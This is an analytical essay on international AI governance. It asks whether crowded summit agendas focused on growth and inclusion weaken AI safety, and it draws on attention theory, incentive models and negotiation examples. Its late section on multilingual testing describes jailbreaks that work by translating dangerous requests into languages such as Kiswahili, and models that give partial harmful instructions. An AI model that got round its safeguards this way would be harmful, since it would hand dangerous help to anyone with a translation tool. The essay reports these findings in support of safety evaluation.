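# How AI governance agendas weigh safety against growth and inclusion

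## What it means for safety to lose priority

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first global summit on artificial intelligence at Bletchley Park and called it the AI Safety Summit. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. In February 2026 India hosted the fourth summit in the series in New Delhi and called it the AI Impact Summit. Safety was no longer in the name, and safe and trusted AI was the subject of one of seven working groups. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the other six subjects as skills, social inclusion, science, resilience and efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic development.

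The contrast in names exaggerates any demotion of safety. A policy agenda is the set of problems that a government or forum is actively working on at a given time, and AI agendas have mixed several aims from the beginning. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union also welcomed efforts towards "inclusive economic growth" and policies to help developing countries build up their AI capacity. Three years later, in November 2026, governments issued a call devoted to AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", then turns immediately to economic progress. The presence of other aims therefore doesn't prove that safety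 has lost priority. Anyone who claims that it has must specify what fell, by which measure, and why.

### Three aims, and two meanings of safety

A safety standard is a requirement or agreed practice, such as testing, incident reporting or a limit on release, meant to prevent serious harm from AI. It may be voluntary or binding. The Paris call just mentioned, organised by the French president Emmanuel Macron, is voluntary. Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026) that the developers that signed it, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, committed to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models. Their evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

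A growth goal is an aim to raise output, investment, adoption or competitiveness through AI. The United States put one on the agenda of the G20, a group of large economies, when it held the group's presidency in 2026. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes a leaders' summit planned for Miami that December with three main themes: deregulation, abundant energy, and innovation in AI and advanced manufacturing.

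An inclusion goal is an aim to let more people benefit from AI and have a say over it, for example through access to computing power, skills training, support for more languages and seats in negotiations. India's government offers more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI models, at subsidised rates of under 100 rupees an hour. The Press Information Bureau puts the going rate elsewhere at more than 200 rupees an hour.

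Growth and inclusion overlap. Cheap computing power widens access for students in small towns and raises output at start-ups. Indian officials describe the purpose as "inclusive innovation", which covers both.

People use "safety" to mean two different things. One is present harm, such as a biased hiring tool, a leak of personal data, or a medical system that works poorly for patients underrepresented in its training data. The other is catastrophic risk, such as a very capable model helping someone build a weapon or acting outside human control. The Bletchley Declaration covers both, listing fairness, privacy and bias among the issues AI raises in areas of daily life like housing, employment and health, and separately warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models.

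Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, gives a hypothetical farming example of present harm. Engineers train an advisory system to be accurate on average, so it can fail in the extreme season when a smallholder most needs it. A confidently wrong forecast then does more damage than a tentative one that turns out right. Ray applies the Bletchley phrase about catastrophic harm to this case, and it may fit what the smallholder faces, although the governments at Bletchley wrote it about frontier models.

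Many disputes about whether safety has lost priority depend on what the speaker means by safety. A week before the New Delhi summit, Abhishek Singh, one of its lead organisers, told the publication Transformer that the safety of frontier models was still on the agenda, but that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley because "the worst has not come true" (*India's AI summit is trying to do too much*). He was talking about catastrophic risk. The Indian government had also selected 13 projects to build tools for safety, bias mitigation, transparency and accountability, much of which concerns present harm. An observer who counts those projects will conclude that safety is gaining priority in India, while one who looks for tests of whether a model can evade its operators may conclude the opposite.

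The choice of what "safety" means also reflects a grievance. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream discussion of AI safety had not adequately included the expertise and realities of the global south. If she is right, some changes that seem like a retreat from safety are correcting that omission, though they could still mean less work on catastrophic risk.

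### Crowding, displacement and dilution

An agenda becomes crowded when it gains aims without a matching increase in time, money and attention. New Delhi had seven themes in place of one, but some of its capacity grew too. Bletchley brought together a little over 150 people for two days, while New Delhi was planned for five days, and more than 100 countries engaged through its working groups. The hours that heads of government and chief executives will give to a summit probably did not grow nearly as much, and neither did the number of points on which dozens of delegations can agree a text. New Delhi was therefore more likely to be crowded at the leaders' level than in its working groups.

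Displacement means that safety loses attention, money or legal force because other topics crowd the agenda. People often assert that cause without defending it. Safety can lose ground even when the agenda has not grown, because a new host cares less about it or because a feared disaster has not arrived. Ray, for example, thinks a summit's outcome depends mostly on the host's commitment, resources and priorities.

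The 2026 G20 helps test whether safety loses priority because agendas are crowded. The American presidency cut the forum's 16 working groups to four tracks. Yet *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, Washington would press the other members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. If safety does badly in a forum with so few tracks, the host's choice of other priorities is a more likely explanation than competition from a long list of aims.

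Dilution means that safety stays on the agenda while its commitments become vaguer or weaker. For example, governments might promise to test every frontier model before release and publish the results, then two years later promise only to exchange best practice on testing. Testing would still be on the agenda, but nobody would be obliged to do it. Before the New Delhi summit, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, a group that organises international dialogue, told Transformer that he feared "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley" and that a good consultant would advise pushing one theme, maybe two. When the reporter asked Singh about the lack of focus, he replied that the agenda was "quite wide and comprehensive". His reply addressed the range of topics, but Miailhe was worried that the resulting commitments would be weak.

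Safety commitments can be diluted even when no other topics crowd the agenda. Governments that meet only to discuss safety can still settle on weak wording, because they disagree about the risks or because one large country refuses to sign anything stronger.

A fall in safety's share of an agenda may not mean a decline, because the absolute effort on safety can rise at the same time. That effort equals safety's share multiplied by the total effort on AI. If safety goes from the only theme to one of seven equal themes, its share drops from 100% to about 14%, but the effort on it still rises if the total has grown more than sevenfold. Totals in this field have grown a great deal. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017, according to Head Topics'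 *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Similarly, the 13 Indian safety projects add to the absolute effort on safety, even though they are a small part of a programme that includes tens of thousands of chips and a planned network of 570 data labs.

The total effort spent on safety is the better guide to whether anyone is doing the work, but it has to be compared with the number and power of the systems that need checking, which may be growing faster than that effort. Safety's share of all governance effort is better evidence of how officials rank their aims, and so of what they might cut first when money gets tight.

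### Five measures of priority

Nobody can observe priority directly. It has to be inferred from what governments write, promise, pay for, set up and enforce, which gives five measures:

1. Words in official texts: how often and how prominently officials write about safety, and in which sense. The New Delhi declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, has a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI" and does not contain the word "safety". Words are easy to count and cost almost nothing to change.
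2. Specific commitments: who has promised to do what, and by when. At the Seoul summit of 2024 frontier developers made commitments on safety testing. A commitment is specific if an outsider could later establish whether the party had kept it.
3. Money and staff: budgets, headcounts and computing power. Gill, drawing on the World Development Report 2026, gives a stark comparison: high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.
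4. Institutions and their remits: whether a responsible body exists and what it may do. Many governments have set up an AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, under one name or another. Existence alone can be hard to pin down. Ray dates the launch of India's institute to March 2024, while the Press Information Bureau wrote in February 2026 that India "is establishing" it.
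5. Binding law: duties that a court or regulator can enforce. The declarations of Bletchley and New Delhi created none.

These measures can point in opposite directions, so accurate reports can disagree about whether safety has lost priority. In a hypothetical country, the government publishes a strategy in 2024 called "Safe AI", which mentions safety 60 times, and gives a testing office 20 staff and $10 million out of a $50 million AI budget. In 2026, a new minister replaces the strategy with "AI for Prosperity", which mentions safety six times. The minister also increases the office to 50 staff and $25 million, out of an AI budget that has grown to $500 million. Mentions of safety have fallen by 90%, while the office's staff and funding have grown to two and a half times their 2024 levels. The office's share of the AI budget has fallen from 20% to 5%.

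Some governments also praise safety but commit to little. In their New Delhi declaration, governments called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational" but made no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) pointed out.

When the measures conflict, money, institutions and law usually deserve more weight than words, because a government has to give something up to provide them. But a law that no one has the staff to enforce may be worth less than a voluntary test that companies run, and a change in wording sometimes signals a coming change in the budget.

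### The forums

Governments set these agendas in several places. The summit series moves from New Delhi to Geneva in June 2027, with prosperity for all and trustworthy, safe use as its two priorities (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, 2026). The UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026), and its Secretary-General planned a special summit on AI safety in Barbados for that November. The large economies also meet as the G7 and the G20, and Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November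 (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). National governments, and the European Union for its members, pass the laws and fund most of the testing, so they are best judged by their spending, institutions and laws, while summits are best judged by their words and commitments.

People who accept these definitions still disagree about how a fuller agenda affects safety. Some argue that adding aims lowers safety's priority, because leaders can attend to only a few problems at once. Others argue that adding growth and inclusion to the agenda helps safety, because more countries will join and fund safety work if they also get something they want. Still others argue that growth and access deserve more of the agenda than they have had, so a smaller place for safety could be right.

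## The view that crowded agendas push safety down

Most people who argue that a fuller agenda has made safety less of a priority follow the risks of advanced AI closely, and they point to the summits in Paris and New Delhi. Nicolas Miailhe feared dilution at New Delhi, while Transformer, the publication he spoke to, wrote that the summit was "trying to be everything to everyone". It argued that the series had lost its original strength, a fairly small group of countries talking about frontier models. That group had reached concrete commitments at Bletchley and Seoul, and nobody expected the same from New Delhi.

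Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a similar warning a year earlier in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. He thought it would be a mistake to combine AI acceleration, extreme risk, inclusion and present harms in one summit programme in India, because he expected confusion, friction between the communities devoted to each, and at best "watered down outputs" on all of them. If he is right, crowding also hurts growth and inclusion, and the argument still lacks a reason why safety in particular would lose.

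Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), makes the stronger claim that growth replaced safety. In her account, governments gradually came to treat AI more as an economic asset than as a hazard, beginning at the Seoul summit.

These accounts show more clearly that safety got less room than why it did. In Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh reports, organisations presented their work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while the main stage focused on investment. But the French hosts had days of events and could have made room for this work. His explanation is that political priorities had changed faster than he and others realised, which would have hurt safety on a short agenda as well. To show that crowding pushes safety down even when nobody has turned against it, the critics need to identify a mechanism. Research on public attention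 and the economics of incentives each suggest one.

### Attention as a scarce resource

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, modelled public problems as competing for attention in several linked arenas, including the news media. Attention to a problem can grow as it spreads between arenas. For example, a newspaper investigation might prompt a parliamentary hearing, which then makes more news. But each arena has a finite "carrying capacity", rival problems compete for the same space, and a problem has to stay dramatic to keep its place, so it can lose attention even if nobody has solved it.

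The communication scholar Jian-Hua Zhu argued in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) that agenda-setting is zero-sum, so a new issue joins the public agenda only at the expense of others. He described a series of increasingly narrow filters. Interest groups can raise a huge number of issues, but an American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* carried about eight. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named at most four or five on average. Zhu considered this last limit the fundamental one, because adding channels increases neither the hours in a day nor the mind's capacity to process information. He thought politicians face the same limits.

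Zhu tested the theory on the three issues that topped American polls between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. Coders counted front-page stories in the *Times* and reports on the evening news of three networks over 48 weeks. Zhu then estimated two opposing flows for each issue: some people shift their concern to it from rival issues when it is covered, and some shift their concern away when the rivals are covered.

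The deficit and the war did compete in this way. Deficit news drew people away from the war, largely around the government shutdown of October 1990. War news drew them back from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and again as the allied military build-up intensified. The recession was an exception, since news about either issue increased concern about it. Zhu attributed this to reporters speculating about the economic damage that the deficit and the war might each do.

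Zhu counted four of the six relationships between issues as competitive, but two of those four were not statistically significant. His opinion data came from only 16 polls, so most of the 48 weekly values were estimates. The study supports competition as a common pattern, with exceptions. The recession result complicates the case against broad AI agendas because it suggests that talk about one topic can raise concern about another when people see the two as causally linked. For example, a summit session on rapid adoption might lead delegates to ask what happens when a widely used system fails.

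A government has thousands of staff, so it can work on far more issues at once than a newspaper reader can. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) describe how specialist communities of officials, legislators and interest groups handle most issues in American government side by side, most of the time. But major changes generally require the attention of the president or Congress, whose agendas have limited room. Attention to one problem leaves less room for others, and this "crowding effect" can rank problems without anyone intending it. A warning that might lead to action when few issues are competing may therefore lead to none when there are many.

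This is the critics' best version of the argument about attention, because it doesn't assume that anyone is hostile to safety. Suppose a government laboratory reports that a new model gives real help in designing a pathogen. In a quiet year, the report reaches the head of government, who calls in the companies. In another year, the same office is busy negotiating chip subsidies and a data-centre deal, and an identical report stays with the specialists, even though no minister has demoted safety.

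Jones and Baumgartner also describe crowding within a single issue. Policymakers can ignore some dimensions of a complex issue for years, even though specialists know about them. Americans saw nuclear power as progress in the 1950s, but by the 1960s they associated it with environmental danger, workplace hazards and the spread of weapons. By analogy, AI could get more attention than ever while leaders think about it almost entirely as a source of growth.

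Their theory predicts that this neglect is temporary, however. When specialists fail to push a problem up to senior policymakers, errors accumulate until policy eventually catches up in a sudden jump. Crowding would therefore delay the response and make it more abrupt. How much harm the delay does depends on whether it is possible to recover from the first failure.

### Effort goes where results are easy to see

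Attention determines what reaches a leader's desk. The officials below also have to divide their working time, and the economics of incentives is more useful for understanding how they do it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure some of them better than others. In that situation, pay affects how workers divide their attention between tasks as well as how hard they work.

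Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents predicted that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Similarly, a factory that pays by the piece may get more goods of worse quality, or its workers may neglect the machines. This can happen even if the workers have nothing against quality or maintenance, because they respond to what the factory pays for.

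An official who has to both promote AI and keep it safe is in a similar position. At the Paris summit, President Macron could announce €109 billion of private investment, but nobody can put a comparable figure on a prevented accident.

A simple illustration shows when this harms safety. An official chooses an amount of effort *g* on growth and an amount *s* on safety. Each unit of effort on growth earns a reward *a*, and each unit on safety earns a reward *b*. The rewards might be promotion, praise or votes. The official's personal cost of all this effort is

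½(*g*² + *s*² + 2*kgs*)

The squared terms mean that each additional hour on a task is more tiring than the one before. The number *k*, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two tasks affect each other. Effort on one task makes the other harder if *k* is positive, as when the same three people have to do both, and easier if *k* is negative.

The official wants the largest possible value of *ag* + *bs* minus the cost. At the best choice, a little more effort on either task earns exactly what it costs, so *a* = *g* + *ks* and *b* = *s* + *kg*. Solving these two equations for *s* gives

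*s* = (*b* − *ka*) / (1 − *k*²)

The university economics lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) derive an equivalent formula. The table shows the effect of raising the reward for growth by half while keeping the reward for safety at 1.

| Interaction (*k*) | Reward for growth (*a*) | Effort on growth (*g*) | Effort on safety (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
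| −0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When the tasks interfere with each other, safety effort halves even though the reward for safety has not fallen. When they help each other, the same change raises safety effort from 2 to 2.33. The dispute about crowded agendas is therefore largely about which case applies, which depends on the sign of *k*.

In the model, a government can protect safety when *k* is positive by raising the reward for safety by *k* for every unit it adds to the reward for growth. In the example, increasing *b* from 1 to 1.25 brings safety effort back to 0.67. If the government adds a growth goal but leaves the reward for safety unchanged, safety effort falls.

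In most of their analysis, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker's cost depends only on the total attention given to all tasks, which guarantees that a bigger reward for one task takes attention from the rest. They do not establish that *k* is positive for any real pair of tasks, but they work out what an employer should do if it is. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for the tasks that compete with it, and sometimes a flat wage is best. Applied to AI, this would mean rewarding officials less for growth because nobody can measure safety well, which few finance ministers would agree to.

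Added aims can weaken safety in another way, even if *k* is zero. Officials usually answer to several masters who care about different results. In the *Incentives for Effort* model, each master gains by discouraging work on the others' tasks, because an agent with less to do will accept lower fixed pay. The rewards therefore partly cancel out. If the masters acted together, they would reward a task at its value divided by 1 + *r*, where *r* rises with the agent's dislike of risk, the burden of effort and the difficulty of measuring results. If *n* masters act separately, the divisor becomes 1 + *nr*. With *r* set at 1, the reward falls from half of the task's value under joint control to a third with two masters and an eighth with seven.

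The result holds only if each master can see and penalise work done for the others, which the notes describe as realistic in politics. Because effort weakens on every task, the result fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction of poor results in every area better than it fits the claim that safety loses to growth.

The legal scholar Eric Biber applied similar reasoning to American government in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argued that agencies with several goals tend to neglect those that are hard to measure and conflict with their main mission. Agencies that must by law both promote and police an industry are clearly at risk of this.

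Safety is very hard to measure. When nothing goes wrong, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a precaution worked or there was no danger in the first place. Abhishek Singh's remark that the worst had not come true since Bletchley is consistent with both exaggerated fears and precautions that helped. The costs of precaution are much easier to see, because when a company delays a product or an investor goes elsewhere, someone soon complains to the minister.

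Growth is hard to measure too, so the contrast with safety can be overstated. Bologa points out that analysts dispute how much AI spending has driven the American economy. Officials can quickly show investment pledges, but these may not lead to growth. Some safety work also produces visible results. At Seoul, governments secured promises from companies to present risk management frameworks in Paris, and anyone can check whether a company produced one. Rewarding such documents would give officials and companies a reason to work on safety, but it could also encourage well-written frameworks that change little about how companies develop their models.

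### Whether an agenda can expand

Governments can add capacity by hiring people, creating agencies and setting up working groups, so work on growth and inclusion does not have to come at the expense of safety. New Delhi's working group on safe and trusted AI, chaired by Brazil and Japan, was to deliver a shared collection of tools for evaluating models and reducing bias, as well as a global governance framework, about which Transformer could find few details. The six other groups did not obviously take anything away from this work.

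The critics can reply that leaders still have the same number of hours. Zhu made a similar point about the news. More channels increased the amount of material, but he found little evidence that they put more issues on the media's agenda, and he was more confident that they did not add issues to the audience's agenda. More working groups may likewise produce more drafts for the same few leaders. The two products in New Delhi fit this idea, since specialists can assemble a collection of tools on their own, whereas a governance framework needs political agreement. One pair of examples is weak evidence, though, and global frameworks are hard to agree on under any conditions.

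There is also some evidence that leaders gave a good share of their time to people with something to invest. In the opinion piece *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam says that about 150 academics attended the Indian summit, among many hundreds of people from industry. Prime Minister Narendra Modi held a roundtable with chief executives, and universities got nothing equivalent. Academics are an imperfect stand-in for safety, since the heads of frontier companies also talk about risk.

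Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that separate workstreams can lose touch with one another and require a lot of money and coordination. They also note that frequent meetings can keep out countries with fewer resources. An agenda that expands by adding meetings may therefore be less inclusive than it looks.

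The objection is therefore much stronger for testing models and gathering evidence, which can expand with staff and money, than for promises between governments.

### Proposals to separate safety

The most developed remedy is in the Oxford memo, where Velasco and colleagues propose splitting the summits into two tracks. The first would deal only with the governance and safety of advanced AI, by which they mean systems at least as capable as today's most powerful ones. It would include countries with strong AI capabilities and the leading AI companies, perhaps with the companies as observers. The second track would be more open and would discuss how advanced AI can serve the public interest. If governments sign a political declaration, Velasco and colleagues advise them to concentrate on the first track.

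The design also guards against a host with other interests. A committee of first-track members would set that track's agenda, and the host would set only the second track's. Past, present and future hosts would coordinate, a small permanent staff would keep records, and technical meetings would be held between the annual summits. This protection is incomplete, however, because the memo leaves hosts with final authority over what their own summit delivers.

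The history of the summit series complicates the case for a narrow agenda. The memo cites Seoul as a precedent for discussing the opportunities of advanced AI alongside its risks. Yet companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed there to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the critics consider a success. Seoul had the same group of 28 participants as Bletchley, while Paris expected more than 90 countries and added topics well beyond frontier AI, such as the future of work. The number of participants may have mattered more than the number of aims. Lucia Velasco, the memo's lead author, gave Transformer one reason why it would: an AI superpower has little incentive to discuss national security with a country far from the frontier.

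Economic theory supports separating growth from safety only under certain conditions. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put the most easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong rewards for the first do not draw effort away from the second. Separate growth and safety tracks would follow that advice. But *Incentives for Effort* recommends giving an agency tasks that make each other easier. If growth and safety do so, meaning *k* is negative, splitting them would lose that benefit.

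Separation also raises the question of which governments to include. The memo's suggested first track contains 15 countries and the European Union, but no African or Latin American government. Velasco and colleagues accept that a select group can look elitist and that a track for advanced AI may create artificial divisions within the field. They think the particular challenges of advanced AI justify a separate track anyway.

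Ó hÉigeartaigh proposes moving safety out of the broad summits and into dedicated processes. Britain and the United States would test frontier models together before release and later bring in allies, and a country such as Singapore might act as an intermediary with China. He argues that Washington would accept this more easily because rules for a few of the most advanced models are less burdensome than society-wide regulation.

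Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet back the two-track plan in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025) and suggest a new forum if it fails. Their model is early nuclear diplomacy, especially the 1955 Geneva conference, where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian uses. By their account, discussing the benefits of nuclear technology drew attention to its safety and helped start Cold War discussions of military risk. This is an odd precedent for separating safety from growth, because the promise of benefits brought people into the discussions.

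These proposals are less independent of one another than they seem, because Miailhe and Velasco both worked on the Oxford memo, and Campos and Touzet cite it. Not everyone worried about AI risk wants a narrower summit. An international governance expert told Transformer that the most important thing was to continue the summit series, so that governments would already have somewhere to meet if something went badly wrong by 2029 or so. A broad summit that many countries want to attend may be more likely to continue than a safety meeting that most of them have no reason to host.

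## The view that growth and inclusion help safety

Most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate, so a meeting devoted only to frontier models offers them little. Defenders of a wider agenda conclude that safety standards will spread further if growth and inclusion come with them. Some want to build coalitions, and argue that governments that gain access to AI and a voice in the rules have a reason to back those rules. Others argue that testers need to know the languages and settings in which people use a model. Still others appeal to trust, and expect people and firms to adopt what they believe is safe. Any one of these arguments could be wrong without the others being wrong, and they support different additions to an agenda. The argument about what testers know, for example, supports inclusion but has very little to do with growth.

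### Access in exchange for standards

According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, the strongest reason to involve more countries may be that rules have to be global to be effective. As with terrorism and cybercrime, bad actors can move or hide their location, and legitimate companies can move too. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on cooperation among AI safety institutes, warns that developers may relocate to wherever standards are weakest. Wider agreement among the institutes would make such havens less likely.

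*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, counts 118 UN members that take no part in any of the seven major AI governance initiatives. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned against combining every AI topic in one summit, co-led the programme that produced the report. His warning is compatible with including more countries, because a country can have a seat in a UN process without every topic being combined in a single programme.

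A seat doesn't make safety standards worth adopting, however. One remedy is issue linkage, which means negotiating separate issues together so that each party gains something it wants. Clare, Manning and Dennis list it among the motives for sharing AI's benefits in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. Leading states could make access to those benefits conditional on adopting common governance frameworks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also suggests that sharing AI resources could draw in states that are not at the forefront of AI.

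*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the list of issues in a negotiation as something the negotiators can choose. Adding an issue can create a zone of possible agreement, meaning a set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but it can also shrink or destroy one.

In an invented example, bloc A contains the countries with frontier developers, and bloc B contains countries that mostly import AI. A safety deal would commit both to common testing and incident reporting. It is worth +4 to A, which fears regulatory havens and unreported accidents, and −1 to B, which has to pay for inspectors. An access deal would give B cheap computing power and training. It is worth +3 to B and −2 to A. Having no deal is worth zero to both.

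| Package | Bloc A | Bloc B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety deal alone | +4 | −1 |
| Access deal alone | −2 | +3 |
| Safety and access | +2 | +2 |
| Safety, access and data storage | −1 | +3 |

Bloc B rejects a standalone safety deal and bloc A rejects a standalone access deal, but both gain from signing the two together. The package works because each bloc concedes on the issue where it loses less than the other gains.

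Now suppose B's negotiators also demand that A's companies store B's data inside B. This is worth +1 to B and −3 to A, so A would lose from the package and leaves. The larger package still yields a net gain of 2, and B could bring A back with a payment worth more than 1. But B would then keep less than the +2 it had before making the demand, so it would do better to drop the clause, provided its negotiators know A's numbers and haven't already promised the clause to voters at home. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that the pioneers of the theory also emphasised that linkage makes negotiating more costly.

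The theory therefore only partly supports a broad summit, because it justifies adding whichever issue helps win agreement on safety but not five others as well.

Sebenius recognised that linkage can also be a way of using power. Suppose B already depends on A's models and would lose 3 if A cut them off. A could threaten to do so unless B signed the safety deal. B would sign, since losing 1 is better than losing 3, but it would be worse off than before the threat. A coalition built this way might look impressive but last only as long as A's leverage. Clare and colleagues warn that some forms of benefit sharing could create this sort of dependence.

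Their other objections concern the numbers in the example. Markets may spread access without any deal. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models is falling. If B would get 2.5 of its 3 units of benefit anyway, the access deal adds only 0.5, so the package leaves B at −0.5 and B refuses. Wider access could also spread dangerous capabilities, which would reduce the value of the safety deal to A. If that value fell below +2, A would gain nothing by paying for access.

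Defenders can answer by choosing more carefully what to offer. Markets are less likely to supply trained inspectors, a permanent institution to employ them, or computing power for public testing. Clare and colleagues think that sharing defensive applications, such as tools that strengthen cybersecurity, probably carries fewer risks than other kinds of sharing. At the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. Such a fund could pay for things that B wants and that also help it do what it agreed to.

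A more serious problem arises if A delivers the access and B's safety promises remain voluntary. B gets +3 if it takes the access and ignores the standards, but only +2 if it honours both halves of the deal. A gives up 2 either way and gains 4 only if B complies, so A should sign only if it thinks compliance is more likely than not. If B instead has to hire inspectors before it receives the computing power, it bears the risk that A won't deliver.

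Delivering access in instalments would help, because each side could stop if the other did, but someone would have to check compliance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify whether states meet agreed standards, with trade as the incentive. Because trade is ongoing, a country has more to lose by defecting than it would after a single grant. Governments have combined safety duties with development help before, in the nuclear and ozone treaties.

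The AI summits have not tried this bargain. More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the New Delhi declaration, but its commitments are voluntary, and Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that it established no mechanism to track them. The signatures are therefore poor evidence that countries would accept costly standards in return for access, and no evidence that they would refuse.

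### Testing in the languages people use

The argument from competence is that including other countries improves safety tests, whatever those countries get in return, because testers who work in one language can miss failures. Abhishek Singh, the New Delhi organiser, made this case at the launch of a research network described in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. He said that most models are tested with predominantly English benchmarks, while India has 22 official languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) finds the same imbalance in safety research and cites earlier work in which prompts in several languages exposed weaknesses in models' safeguards.

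Such weaknesses also affect people who don't speak the language, because anyone with a translation tool can put a dangerous request into a language where safeguards fail, such as Kiswahili, and translate the answer back. This argument therefore applies to catastrophic risk as well as to present harm.

The best evidence comes from a joint exercise that government institutes carried out in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which Singapore's institute led and which tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). A separate model judged whether each answer was safe and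 relevant. Speakers of each language then judged the answers too, and their verdict prevailed where they disagreed with the model.

Safeguards in other languages were usually somewhat weaker than in English, though every language stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English result. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Jailbreaking produced much worse results. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In several languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, a model might give a warning, then part of the harmful instructions.

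In these results, safety doesn't consistently decline as languages become less common. Japanese and Korean are well-resourced languages. English did worse than other languages on privacy, trailing the best non-English result by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. Kiswahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points between the two models, which suggests that a developer's choices can matter as much as the language.

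The disagreements between people and the automated judge are more worrying. They exceeded 5% in six of the ten languages and reached 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked whether it could be DNA tested. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The automated judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human judge thought it encouraged the user to go ahead. A developer who relies on automated judging and employs nobody who reads the language may never learn about such answers.

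Testers sometimes need to know the culture as well as the language. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts about malicious uses no longer made sense as tests in that setting. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture because literal translation doesn't fix such problems.

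The exercise was small, with few human judges for most languages and a single run in each. The models were also well behind the frontier by 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The institutes used a similar method in a later exercise on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools, which is described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). They translated English tests into eight other languages and used two automated judges. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that those judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

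Tests before release can't catch everything, so a country also needs people to respond when a deployed system fails. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who pointed out how few incident response teams low-income countries have, told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the danger comes both from frontier models and from any AI that people deploy without adequate safeguards or an understanding of the local context. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said at an event summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* that rules exist only on paper without dedicated agencies to enforce them.

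### Taking part and having a say

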